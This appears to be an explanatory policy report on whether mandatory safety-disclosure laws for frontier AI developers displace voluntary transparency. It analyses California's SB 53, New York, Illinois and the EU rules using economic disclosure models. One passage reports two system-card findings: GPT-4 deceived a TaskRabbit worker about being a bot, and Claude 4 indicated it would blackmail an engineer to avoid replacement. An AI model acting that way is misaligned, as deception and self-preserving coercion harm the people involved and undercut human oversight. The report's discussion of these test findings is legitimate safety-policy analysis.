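# Would mandatory safety disclosure by frontier AI developers crowd out voluntary transparency?

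## What must AI developers disclose by law, and what do they publish by choice?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the largest and most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Before any law required it, several of them began publishing how they test their models for severe dangers and what they do about the dangers they find. Since January 1, 2026, a California statute has made part of that publication compulsory. New York and Illinois have enacted similar statutes that start to apply in 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Each of these regimes sets a legal minimum, and companies remain free to publish more. The question is whether a mandate displaces disclosure that companies would otherwise have made by choice, an effect economists call crowding out.

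### Frontier models, safety frameworks and system cards

A foundation model is an AI model that learns from a broad body of data and that developers can adapt to many different tasks. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models at a given time. Legislators need a more precise definition, so they count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Progress in AI has come mostly from using more resources for training, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), so the most advanced models are generally the ones that took the most computation to train. California's threshold is 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), including the original training run and any later fine-tuning.

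A safety framework is a developer's published plan for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. A typical framework sets out capability thresholds, such as the ability to give expert help to someone making a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will put in place if tests show that a model has crossed one. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a particular model and describes the company's tests of it, the risks they revealed and the safeguards the company added.

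AI developers have published some unflattering findings in their system cards. The Assembly committee cited two of them to explain why legislators worried about loss of control. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 described a test in which the model tried to hire a person through TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, and claimed to have impaired vision when the person asked whether it was a bot. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 described an experiment in which the model learned that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. The model then indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer. No law in force at the time required either company to publish these results.

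California's legislature found that the major developers had already made voluntarily publishing frameworks an industry best practice. It justified a mandate by noting that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. Both points appear in the statute's findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, a public database of AI legislation. New York's legislature adopted the passage almost word for word.

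### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, grew out of a failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, which would have created a state board to oversee frontier developers and set auditing standards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared in June 2025. He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traces the logic of SB 53 to that report. Under this approach, companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, because they hold much of the technical expertise, and government bodies check their claims. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also describes SB 53 as adopting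 key elements of the report.

The statute develops the trusting half of that formula much more fully than the verifying half. The Assembly committee recorded that, to meet opponents' concerns, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also moved risk assessments of models that companies use internally out of public view.

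A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties relevant here apply to large frontier developers.

Nearly all of those duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.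 Bias in a model's answers and harm to an individual user's mental health fall outside this definition, so anything a developer publishes on those subjects is voluntary under SB 53.

Every large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects. Four form the core of risk management: how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews both when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, and how it uses outside assessors. The other six are national and international standards, revisions to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), responses to safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from the company's own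 use of its models.

This list sets the subjects a company must cover, but the company decides how much detail to give. According to the Assembly committee, the bill prescribes no particular standards, and developers need only explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A company could address the item on thresholds with a table of measurable test results or, it seems, with a paragraph of general description.

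A large developer must comply with its own framework or face a civil penalty. It can still drop a commitment from the framework, but when it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this satisfies the requirement. Developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best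 practice in their disclosures, and the statute attaches no benefit to doing so.

Some required disclosures go only to officials. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Both kinds of document are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated report on incidents each year.

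The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow too. Stealing a model's weights counts only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. SB 53 doesn't require developers to tell the public about incidents, so any public account a company gives goes beyond the statute.

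A developer may redact parts of the documents it publishes where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The statute also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its management and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. The ban is not limited to documents the law requires, so it also covers what a company says about catastrophic risk in a voluntary blog post. This is one reason to ask later whether liability makes companies say less or speak more vaguely.

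Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and only large developers face the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. A single fine is trivial for the biggest developers, so any deterrent must come largely from the publicity of a lawsuit or the prospect of several violations at once.

Much of what a system card can contain therefore exceeds the Californian minimum. The law requires summaries of assessments and their results, so publishing the methods, full scores and transcripts of a model's behaviour is voluntary. Companies must disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement but can withhold the evaluators' reports. They don't have to publish any report on a model they use only internally. Crowding out would therefore appear as a decline in these voluntary disclosures.

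### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, follows SB 53 closely, but some of the small differences bear on the question. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles the same ten subjects, which leaves less room for a vague answer. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services administers the law and may consider additional publication requirements, so New York's minimum could rise without a new statute.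 The RAISE Act lacks SB 53's sentence encouraging disclosure beyond the minimum.

Illinois kept that sentence and restored the audit requirement that California gave up. Under SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to examine its compliance. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and reports any material deviations from the law's requirements. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies this as the first state mandate for independent safety audits. The fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). This mandate could add to what the public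 learns, because companies would probably never choose to publish an auditor's list of their failings.

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. A Code of Practice offers one recognised way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must prove their compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the Commission's list. The Act's duties for these providers began to apply on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

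Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories disclose more to officials than to the public. They publish summaries of their frameworks and of their reports on particular models only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They may remove commercially sensitive material and anything that would undermine their safeguards. They need not publish anything about a model that qualifies as at least similarly safe to an existing one. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, can request detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, evaluations and safety mitigations. It also receives incident reports, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

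| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Framework; report with each new model; reasons for changes to the framework | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports (15 days) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Applies from January 1, 2027 | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports (72 hours) |
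| Illinois, SB 315 | Applies from January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit summary and a redacted audit report | Summaries of internal-use risk; incident reports (72 hours); unredacted audit material |
| EU Code of Practice | Open to signature since 2025; one route to compliance with the AI Act | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where necessary for systemic risk | Incident reports (2 to 15 days for the first); technical detail on request |

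Only the Californian and European rules have had time to have any effect. The European rules also make it hard to separate required from voluntary publication, because a company must comply somehow but can choose to do so by signing the Code and publishing a summary under it.

### Two predictions

Several trade associations opposed SB 53 or asked for amendments, but Anthropic backed it, arguing that a mandate would stop companies from quietly dropping disclosures they now make voluntarily. A company may stop publishing voluntarily when it no longer finds it worthwhile, for example because a rival has stopped or its own test results have become embarrassing. A law removes that option only for the disclosures it lists.

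The contrary worry is that companies will do only what the law lists. Lawyers would replace researchers in writing safety documents, the documents would cover only the ten statutory subjects, and companies would in practice treat the legal minimum as a maximum. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, suggests how this could happen. Anyone may copy its sample wording, which draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53 and existing company policies. METR warns that it considers the document neither state of the art nor what it would recommend if there were no regulatory requirements. This is evidence of a gap between a framework written for regulators and the one an expert body would choose, but it is not evidence that any company has moved from the better version to the worse.

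Both predictions could come true, because Anthropic's argument concerns the disclosures that a law requires and the worry concerns those it leaves out. SB 53 might ensure that developers keep publishing their frameworks while their system cards become less detailed. Whether the public then knew more or less about frontier AI would depend on which documents had been more informative.

### What would count as crowding out

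A mandate crowds out voluntary disclosure if it causes companies to disclose less voluntarily than they would have without it, and crowds it in if it causes them to disclose more. On January 1, 2026, every large developer's framework became compulsory in California, so the amount of voluntary disclosure fell even though no developer had taken anything down. To avoid counting this relabelling as crowding out, a comparison must follow the same items before and after that date, and include only items that the law does not require.

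Crowding out can take more than one form:

- **Withdrawal.** The company stops publishing something the law does not require, such as test results on risks below the catastrophic threshold.
- **Dilution.** The company still covers the subject but says less, or says it more vaguely. A numerical threshold might become a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.
- **Relocation.** The company moves information or promises to another channel. SB 53 supplies a confidential one for internal-use risks, and a company that fears penalties for breaking its framework could move its firmer promises into a document with no legal force. In that last case readers lose no information, but they lose a commitment that the state could enforce.

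The remaining possibilities are that voluntary disclosure stays the same or increases ("crowding in"). For example, a company might start publishing its outside evaluators' full reports because it now has to state how far they were involved.

The reference to what would have happened otherwise does most of the work in the definition. Let *B* be the amount a company published above the minimum before the law, *A* the amount it published afterwards, and *N* the amount it would have published in that later period had there been no law. Then

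*A* − *B* = (*A* − *N*) + (*N* − *B*).

The left side is the observable change in disclosure. The first term on the right is the effect of the law, which is negative if the law crowds out disclosure. The second term is the effect of everything else that changed. Suppose a company published ten test results above the minimum in 2025 and seven in 2026. If stronger competition would have cut the number to seven without the law, the law had no effect. If competition would have cut it to five, the law crowded in two results, even though disclosure fell. If the company would have published twelve without the law, the law crowded out five, even though the number fell by only three. Crowding out can also occur when disclosure holds steady, if better testing would otherwise have given the company more to report.

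A fall in disclosure after January 2026 does not by itself show that SB 53 caused it. Developers may publish less because their models have become more dangerous to describe in detail, because rivals have begun to learn too much from their model cards, or because faster releases leave less time to write. Companies could also have adjusted their documents well before the Californian duties began, since SB 53 had been before the legislature since January 2025 and the EU Code appeared in July 2025.

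Nobody can observe *N* directly, so researchers have to approximate it. They can compare subjects the law covers with subjects it doesn't, or covered companies with companies below the thresholds, and they can read the reasons developers give for changing a document. Each method is weak when there are only a few large developers, all of whom watch one another. If a company outside the law copies the less detailed cards of a company inside it, comparing the two will show no effect.

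## Why would a company disclose unforced, and how does a mandate change its calculation?

Since the early 1980s economists have modelled how a company decides what to tell buyers or shareholders when no rule compels it. These models offer one way to reason about what an AI developer would have published without SB 53. In them, a company publishes if it gains more from outsiders' improved opinion of it than it loses by publishing. A mandate can change both the gain and the loss, so it can increase voluntary disclosure as well as reduce it.

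Suppose every developer has a safety score, *x*, between 0 and 100. The company knows its own score, but outsiders, such as customers, investors or prospective employees, know only that all scores are equally likely. If a company discloses, it proves its exact score and outsiders value it at *x*. If it stays silent, they value it at the average score of all the silent companies. A company therefore discloses when *x* minus the cost of disclosure is higher than that average. No real company's safety fits on a single scale, but this simplification makes it possible to trace the effect of one change at a time.

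### Why silence looks like bad news

Suppose disclosure costs nothing and companies' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If every company were silent, outsiders would value each at the average, 50. A company scoring 80 could then gain 30 points by publishing, and every other company above 50 would also gain. Once those companies publish, outsiders value the silent ones, which score between 0 and 50, at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 then do better by publishing, which lowers outsiders' valuation of the remaining silent companies to 12.5. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only a company scoring zero has no reason to publish.

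Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrated the argument with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers can see that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples. The seller may not lie, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says that a box contains at least six apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers can reason this way without any experience of the seller, because they only have to ask which seller would gain from saying so little. The result therefore holds even for a monopolist who will never deal with the same customers again and so has the strongest incentive to mislead them.

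Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved essentially the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data but can't misreport them. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will choose a vaguer report only if it leaves the buyer at least as optimistic. If vagueness sometimes left the buyer more optimistic than the full data would, and never less, the buyer would overestimate quality on average. A rational buyer doesn't do that, so the salesman never gains from being vague. Milgrom calls the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

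If unraveling worked perfectly, a disclosure mandate would add nothing. Grossman concluded that a law against lying is enough where disclosure is free, but he urged extreme caution in applying this to policy because the theorem fails when disclosure is costly. He also saw a possible use for mandates where buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many hidden defects a house might have. AI could present a similar problem, because outsiders who have never heard of a dangerous capability can't hold a company's silence about it against the company.

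Sceptical readers also get less information from a company when their time is limited. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that each omitted fact is no better than the worst one reported, but never learns how much worse. A developer with hundreds of test results and busy readers is in roughly the salesman's position. A law that lists compulsory subjects gives the developer less choice over what to report.

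### Why some companies stay silent anyway

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure stops the unraveling early. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, gives the condition for the stopping point. A company exactly at the threshold, *t*, must do equally well by disclosing and by staying silent. Disclosure leaves it with *t* − *c*, where *c* is the cost. Silence leaves it with the average of all scores below *t*, which is *t*/2 when all scores are equally likely. So

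*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If the cost is 10, the threshold is 20, and the 80% of companies above it disclose. The process of elimination is the same as before. When silence is valued at 50, only companies above 60 publish, because they need to recover the cost. That lowers the value of silence to 30, so companies above 40 publish, then those above 30, then those above 25, until the threshold settles at 20. A company with a score of 15 stays silent because it would keep 5 if it published and gets 10 if it doesn't. If the cost were 50 or more, no company would publish.

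Companies as a group lose from this competition. Outsiders' valuations are right on average, so disclosure moves value from one company to another without adding any, and 80% of companies pay 10 to disclose. The average company ends up with 42, compared with 50 if nobody had disclosed. Smith observes that a company would rather commit in advance never to disclose. The public might still benefit from what it learns, but the companies' losses are a reason to expect them to welcome any change that made silence less damaging.

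How much disclosure hurts a company may depend on how its rivals respond. Smith notes that a company has every reason to publish good news that discourages its rivals, as news of a technical lead might. If the news would also help rivals, such as by revealing strong demand for a common product, the company has more to lose by publishing it. By this logic, a developer should be more willing to report that its safeguards work than to explain how they work.

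The cost of disclosure doesn't explain why managers often withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argued that they can do this because outsiders can't be sure they have anything to disclose. An uninformed manager can't prove ignorance, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for an uninformed one. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed this explanation further in 1988.

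Even when disclosure is free, a little doubt about whether a company has information about its own safety is enough to let low-scoring companies stay silent. Suppose that one company in 16 has no such information. The threshold above which informed companies disclose is again 20. The uninformed company has an expected score of 50, and a fifth of the 15 informed companies, or three, score below 20, with an average of 10. The average for these four silent companies is (50 + 3 × 10)/4 = 20, exactly what a company at the threshold would get by disclosing.

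Smith suggests that cost is the likelier explanation for silence when managers plainly have the information, as when a company blacks out parts of a contract. Doubt about whether they have it fits cases like clinical trials, whose results arrive at times outsiders can't predict. Both explanations might apply to AI developers. Outsiders know that a large developer has assessed its models for catastrophic risk, because Californian law requires a summary, but they may not know whether it has also tested them for, say, effects on users' mental health.

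A mandate can therefore encourage voluntary disclosure just by showing that information exists. Once SB 53 makes a developer state how much outside evaluators were involved, a company that withholds their report can no longer appear to have no report. In the example with free disclosure, removing doubt about whether a company has information raises the share of informed companies that disclose from 80% to 100%.

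### Four changes to the rules

The rest of the analysis again assumes that every company is informed and disclosure costs 10. A mandate might change the cost, force some companies to disclose, or give outsiders some information about every company. The table shows four cases. Its last column measures how poorly informed outsiders are, using the average squared gap between a company's true score and outsiders' estimate of it, with the gap counted as zero for companies that disclose.

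| Rule | Silent companies | Value of silence | Voluntary disclosure | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mandate, cost 10 | 0–20 | 10 | 80% | 6.7 |
| Publishing becomes cheaper, cost 4 | 0–8 | 4 | 92% | 0.4 |
| Liability raises the cost to 20 | 0–40 | 20 | 60% | 53.3 |
| Companies below 10 must disclose | 10–30 | 20 | 70% (80% in total) | 6.7 |
| Compulsory label shows whether *x* is above 50 | 0–20 and 50–70 | 10 and 60 | 60% | 13.3 |

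### Cheaper publishing and greater liability

A mandate could make voluntary publication cheaper because required and voluntary disclosures share much of the same expense. A developer that must already employ people to write a safety framework, and lawyers to review it, can add an extra test result for little more. Standard formats also lower the cost. If the cost falls from 10 to 4, the threshold falls from 20 to 8 and 92% of companies disclose. Companies between 8 and 20 now publish partly because it is cheaper and partly because other companies' disclosures have reduced the value of silence from 10 to 4.

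Liability has the opposite effect and discourages disclosure. Because SB 53's ban on misleading statements also covers voluntary ones, the Attorney General might challenge any extra sentence a company publishes about catastrophic risk. If this doubles the cost to 20, the threshold rises to 40 and disclosure falls to 60%. The loss of information is much larger than the loss of disclosure. The mean squared error rises eightfold, because the silent group is twice as big and its members also differ more from one another.

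These calculations assume that disclosure costs every company the same amount, and Smith reports that economists commonly criticise Verrecchia's model on this point. Liability might cost the most for companies that are unsure of their own results. But whatever the exact figures, anything that makes voluntary statements riskier enlarges the group of companies that stay silent.

Liability for omissions can instead make disclosures longer but less informative. Grossman considered the American rule that a company issuing new shares must disclose every material fact. Because buyers can sue over an omitted fact when something goes wrong, companies protect themselves by disclosing an enormous amount, much of it irrelevant. Readers then have to pay to interpret it, and the disclosures may be too noisy to distinguish a good company from a bad one, even though a page count would show more disclosure.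 SB 53 is less exposed to this problem than securities law because it lists ten subjects instead of requiring every material fact.

### When the law compels bad news

Now suppose that the cost is 10 and the law requires only companies with scores below 10 to disclose. This looks like a pure addition, since none of them was disclosing before. But their departure improves the silent group. The average of the scores between 10 and *t* is (10 + *t*)/2, so the threshold solves

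*t* − 10 = (10 + *t*)/2, which gives *t* = 30.

Companies between 20 and 30 used to publish to avoid being mistaken for the very worst. Now that the very worst have identified themselves, silence is worth 20 and these companies stop publishing, which is the simplest form of withdrawal. Voluntary disclosure falls from 80% to 70% and the law adds 10%, so the total stays at 80%. Outsiders are no better informed on average.

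Companies that score between 10 and 30 gain from the mandate. A company with a score of 15 used to get 10 by staying silent and now gets 20. Mediocre companies could therefore have a selfish reason to support a law that exposes the worst ones.

The exact offset depends on all scores being equally common. Suppose instead that the frequency of scores rises steadily from zero at a score of 0 to a peak at 50, then falls steadily back to zero at 100. The mandate then lowers the share of companies that disclose from 82% to 78%. It forces the few companies scoring below 10 to disclose, but a larger number stop disclosing in the more crowded range above the old threshold.

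Jeremy Bertomeu, Igor Vaysman and Wenjie Xue analysed this kind of rule in 2021 and regarded the drop in voluntary disclosure as desirable. In their model, as Franke and Simons describe it in *Enforcement and disclosure* (2023), forcing the worst companies to disclose removes them from the silent group and so prevents excessive voluntary disclosure. It is excessive in that companies spend money to distinguish themselves from others when a narrower mandate could partly do this for them. Whether losing those disclosures makes sense for AI depends on how the public would have used them. A middling developer's test results might help a regulator or another developer prevent harm, and a calculation based only on disclosure costs omits that benefit.

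Franke and Simons also consider companies that break the law. In their model, disclosure is free, but some companies have no information to disclose. An informed company must disclose if its value is below a legal threshold, and it risks detection and a penalty if it stays silent. The lowest-value companies comply because they are the most likely to be caught and would face a large penalty. The highest-value companies disclose voluntarily. Those in the middle stay silent, some legally and some illegally. Compliance can be low. If the chance of detection rises in proportion to how far a company's value is below the threshold, reaching certainty at a value of zero, and an offender pays only the amount by which it was overvalued, then only companies in the lower half of the range covered by the law comply.

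Stronger enforcement makes more of these companies comply, which raises the value of staying silent and leads some good companies to stop disclosing voluntarily. In the paper's numerical results, fewer companies' information becomes public, even counting the companies that enforcement exposes. Yet the average error in companies' market valuations also falls, because the errors the law removes are larger than the ones it creates. Counting documents can therefore be a misleading way to measure crowding out, since the public can be better informed even when the number of voluntary disclosures drops.

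A duty to report bad news would set off this chain only if outsiders could see which companies had reported. California's incident reports are confidential, so a developer with no incidents gains nothing from its rivals' reports. The audit summaries that Illinois will require from 2028 come closer to the model because the public will be able to read about a company's failings. A rival with a clean but undistinguished record then has less need to volunteer evidence of its own safety.

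A real mandate is likely to combine several of these effects. If companies scoring below *m* must disclose and disclosure costs *c*, companies scoring above *m* + 2*c* disclose voluntarily, which is 100 − *m* − 2*c* per cent of them all. A mandate that covers the lowest 10% and cuts the cost from 10 to 4 therefore raises voluntary disclosure from 80% to 82%, and total disclosure to 92%. If it cut the cost by less than 5, it would crowd out voluntary disclosure overall.

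### When the law supplies a rough grade

SB 53 is closer to a different kind of rule. It requires all large developers, good and bad, to provide summaries, but lets them choose the level of detail. Suppose every company must carry a label that shows only whether its score is above or below 50. Disclosing the exact score remains voluntary and costs 10.

The label splits the companies into two groups, and each unravels separately. Nothing changes below 50, where companies from 0 to 20 still stay silent. In the upper group, the average silent score is (50 + *t*)/2, so the threshold is 70. A company with a score of 65 used to publish because outsiders would have valued it at 10 if it stayed silent. Now outsiders who see the label will value it at 60 if it says nothing more, which beats the 55 it would keep after the cost of disclosure. Precise disclosure falls to 60% and the mean squared error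 doubles. The public still learns something about the safety of companies between 50 and 70, but less than before, so this is a case of dilution.

A law that gives the public true information about every company can still leave people less informed than they would be without the law. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) proved a related result in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*: when disclosing verifiable information is costly, better information from another source can leave the audience worse off.

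A rough compulsory label is more useful when fewer companies would disclose without it. In this example, the label does harm if more than about 37% of companies would have disclosed anyway, and does good if fewer would have. If the cost of disclosing were 50, no company would disclose with or without the label, and the label would cut the mean squared error from 833 to 208.

A mandate's effect also depends on why companies are silent. In the version where disclosure is free and one company in 16 is uninformed, a label based on a regulator's own tests changes the thresholds to 10 in the lower group and 60 in the upper one. The share of informed companies that disclose stays at 80%, and the mean squared error falls by three quarters. *Disclosing to Informed Traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2023) describes the same division in earlier theory, where public information crowds out voluntary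 disclosure in Verrecchia's work on costs but leaves it unchanged in Jung and Kwon's model.

Banerjee and colleagues then found conditions under which public information increases voluntary disclosure. Their innovation is to give investors some private information about the company. When a company stays silent, investors trade on that information, so the share price partly reflects the company's true value. A strong company can therefore save the cost of disclosure and rely on investors to recognise its strength. If a mandate gives everyone better public information, investors put less weight on their private information. A silent company's share price then follows its true value less closely, which gives a strong company more reason to disclose.

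This effect is stronger when disclosure is expensive and investors' own information is precise. When disclosure costs are low enough that more than half of companies already disclose, Banerjee and colleagues found the usual crowding out. Crowding in can occur for another reason when investors are unsure whether a silent company's managers have any information. Silent companies can be overvalued because it is risky to bet against a company that may have no news, and better public information reduces this benefit of staying silent. An earlier version of the paper, *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021), concludes that mandates tend to replace voluntary disclosure where companies were already likely to provide it.

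The overvaluation comes from the mechanics of share trading and has no obvious counterpart in opinions about AI safety. But the effect of private research might carry over to AI. Customers and academics test released models themselves, and a developer with a strong model may count on them to notice its strengths. If they came to rely on compulsory summaries instead, that developer would have to publish more to stand out.

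Laws like SB 53 also compel disclosure on one subject while leaving related subjects to choice. Eti Einhorn modelled this in 2005 with a company that has two pieces of information and must report one. According to Franke and Simons, the required report affects voluntary disclosure because the two pieces are correlated. Banerjee and colleagues add that some patterns of correlation make compulsory and voluntary disclosure complements. The effect of the catastrophic-risk summary on each voluntary disclosure could therefore depend on how much the summary reveals about it. If readers can learn most of what they want to know about a company's cybersecurity tests from the summary, the company gains little by publishing the full results. The summary probably reveals almost nothing about bias, so it shouldn't have much effect on what the company publishes on that subject.

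### When a compulsory report makes voluntary claims believable

All the calculations so far assume that companies disclose truthfully. Grossman and Milgrom could assume this because a buyer can check a claim, for example by counting apples, or because the law forbids lying. Without this assumption, any company in the example could claim a score of 100, so outsiders would ignore such claims and value every company at 50. No company would then pay to make a claim.

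In 1998 Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer proposed that a compulsory report can solve this problem. Much of what managers would like to tell investors can't be checked at the time. An audited report may arrive too late to be news, but investors can compare it with what the manager told them earlier. Expecting that comparison gives managers a reason to be truthful, so investors can take what they say more seriously. Accounting researchers call this the confirmation hypothesis. In the example, suppose that a later audit would expose any false score and that the penalty is high enough to deter lying. Companies scoring above 20 can now disclose credibly, and informative voluntary disclosure rises from zero to 80%. Evidence from securities markets, discussed later, bears on whether this happens in practice.

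The mechanism works only if someone checks the facts the company has been talking about. SB 53 requires no audits, so it offers little confirmation beyond the threat of a lawsuit. An Illinois auditor could confirm that a developer carried out the evaluations it promised in its framework, which would support the company's own statements about them. The auditor would probably not address a claim that a model is good for lonely teenagers.

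A ban on false statements encourages voluntary disclosure by making a company's claims more credible, but discourages it by making them more expensive. The added credibility could matter more if outsiders would not otherwise believe the company. If they already trust its system cards, the ban mostly adds cost.

### An audience that penalises silence

Unraveling also requires outsiders to think less of a company for staying silent. Suppose half of them ignore silence and value every silent company at 50. If a company's valuation is the average of the two groups' opinions, the threshold rises from 20 to about 47 and only 53% of companies disclose. If all outsiders ignore silence, the threshold is 60 and 40% disclose. If outsiders don't care about safety at all, no company has a reason to disclose. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* found a similar pattern in a model of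 share sales, where the disclosure threshold falls as investors become more likely to be informed.

The same scepticism causes some companies to stop disclosing voluntarily when those below 10 must disclose. If outsiders still value every silent company at 50 whatever the law requires, companies above 60 publish both before and after the mandate, so the law adds ten percentage points of disclosure without displacing any. An industry will therefore have less voluntary disclosure if outsiders infer nothing from silence, but a mandate will also crowd out less of it by this route. How sceptical AI developers' audiences are is a factual question, taken up later.

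Smith points out that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits over delay. AI developers have also disclosed bad news, as when Anthropic reported the blackmail experiment. That report could fit the example if readers took it as evidence of thorough testing, and so of a high overall score. The company may also have cared about something other than its valuation on the day.

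In his survey *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia himself found no unifying theory, only highly stylised models that each address a small part of the problem. The models are most useful for showing what to look for in the evidence, such as whether a law made publishing cheaper and whether outsiders began to treat bare compliance as good enough.

These models also simplify by assuming that a mandate changes companies' payoffs but not what they want. If some developers publish because their researchers believe it is right, a legal requirement might change that belief, and the thresholds calculated here would not capture this effect.

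## Can a legal requirement weaken the motive to do more than it asks?

People often do useful things because they think them right or want others to think well of them. A payment, a fine or an order can weaken these motives, an effect known as motivational crowding out. In the disclosure models, a company stops publishing when the cost exceeds the gain in outsiders' opinion of its safety. With motivational crowding out, the rule changes what the act means to the person doing it or to those watching, so a mandate could reduce voluntary disclosure even if publishing cost as much as before.

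The idea entered policy debate through blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors gave blood unpaid, with the United States, where many people sold it. He argued that a market in blood discourages giving because it turns a gift to strangers into a sale. Comparing two countries can't isolate the effect of payment from their other differences, so later researchers turned to models and experiments.

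### How incentives obscure motives

Bénabou and Tirole's *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* models people who differ in how altruistic and how greedy they are, and who care about their reputation or their self-respect. Giving blood for free shows generosity, but when donors are paid, observers can't tell whether a donor is generous or needs the money. Payment adds a financial reason to give but makes giving weaker evidence of generosity, so giving can fall overall. Punishment creates the same doubt, because a person who acts under threat of a fine may only be trying to avoid it.

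Suppose half of all developers care about safety for its own sake, and only they publish a safety framework before the law requires one. Anyone who sees a framework then knows that a careful developer wrote it. Once a law requires every developer to publish one, the chance that a framework comes from a careful developer drops to 50%, which is what observers would have guessed without seeing it. The public loses no documents, because the careful developers still have to publish their frameworks. But those developers now need another way to stand out, such as publishing extra test results.

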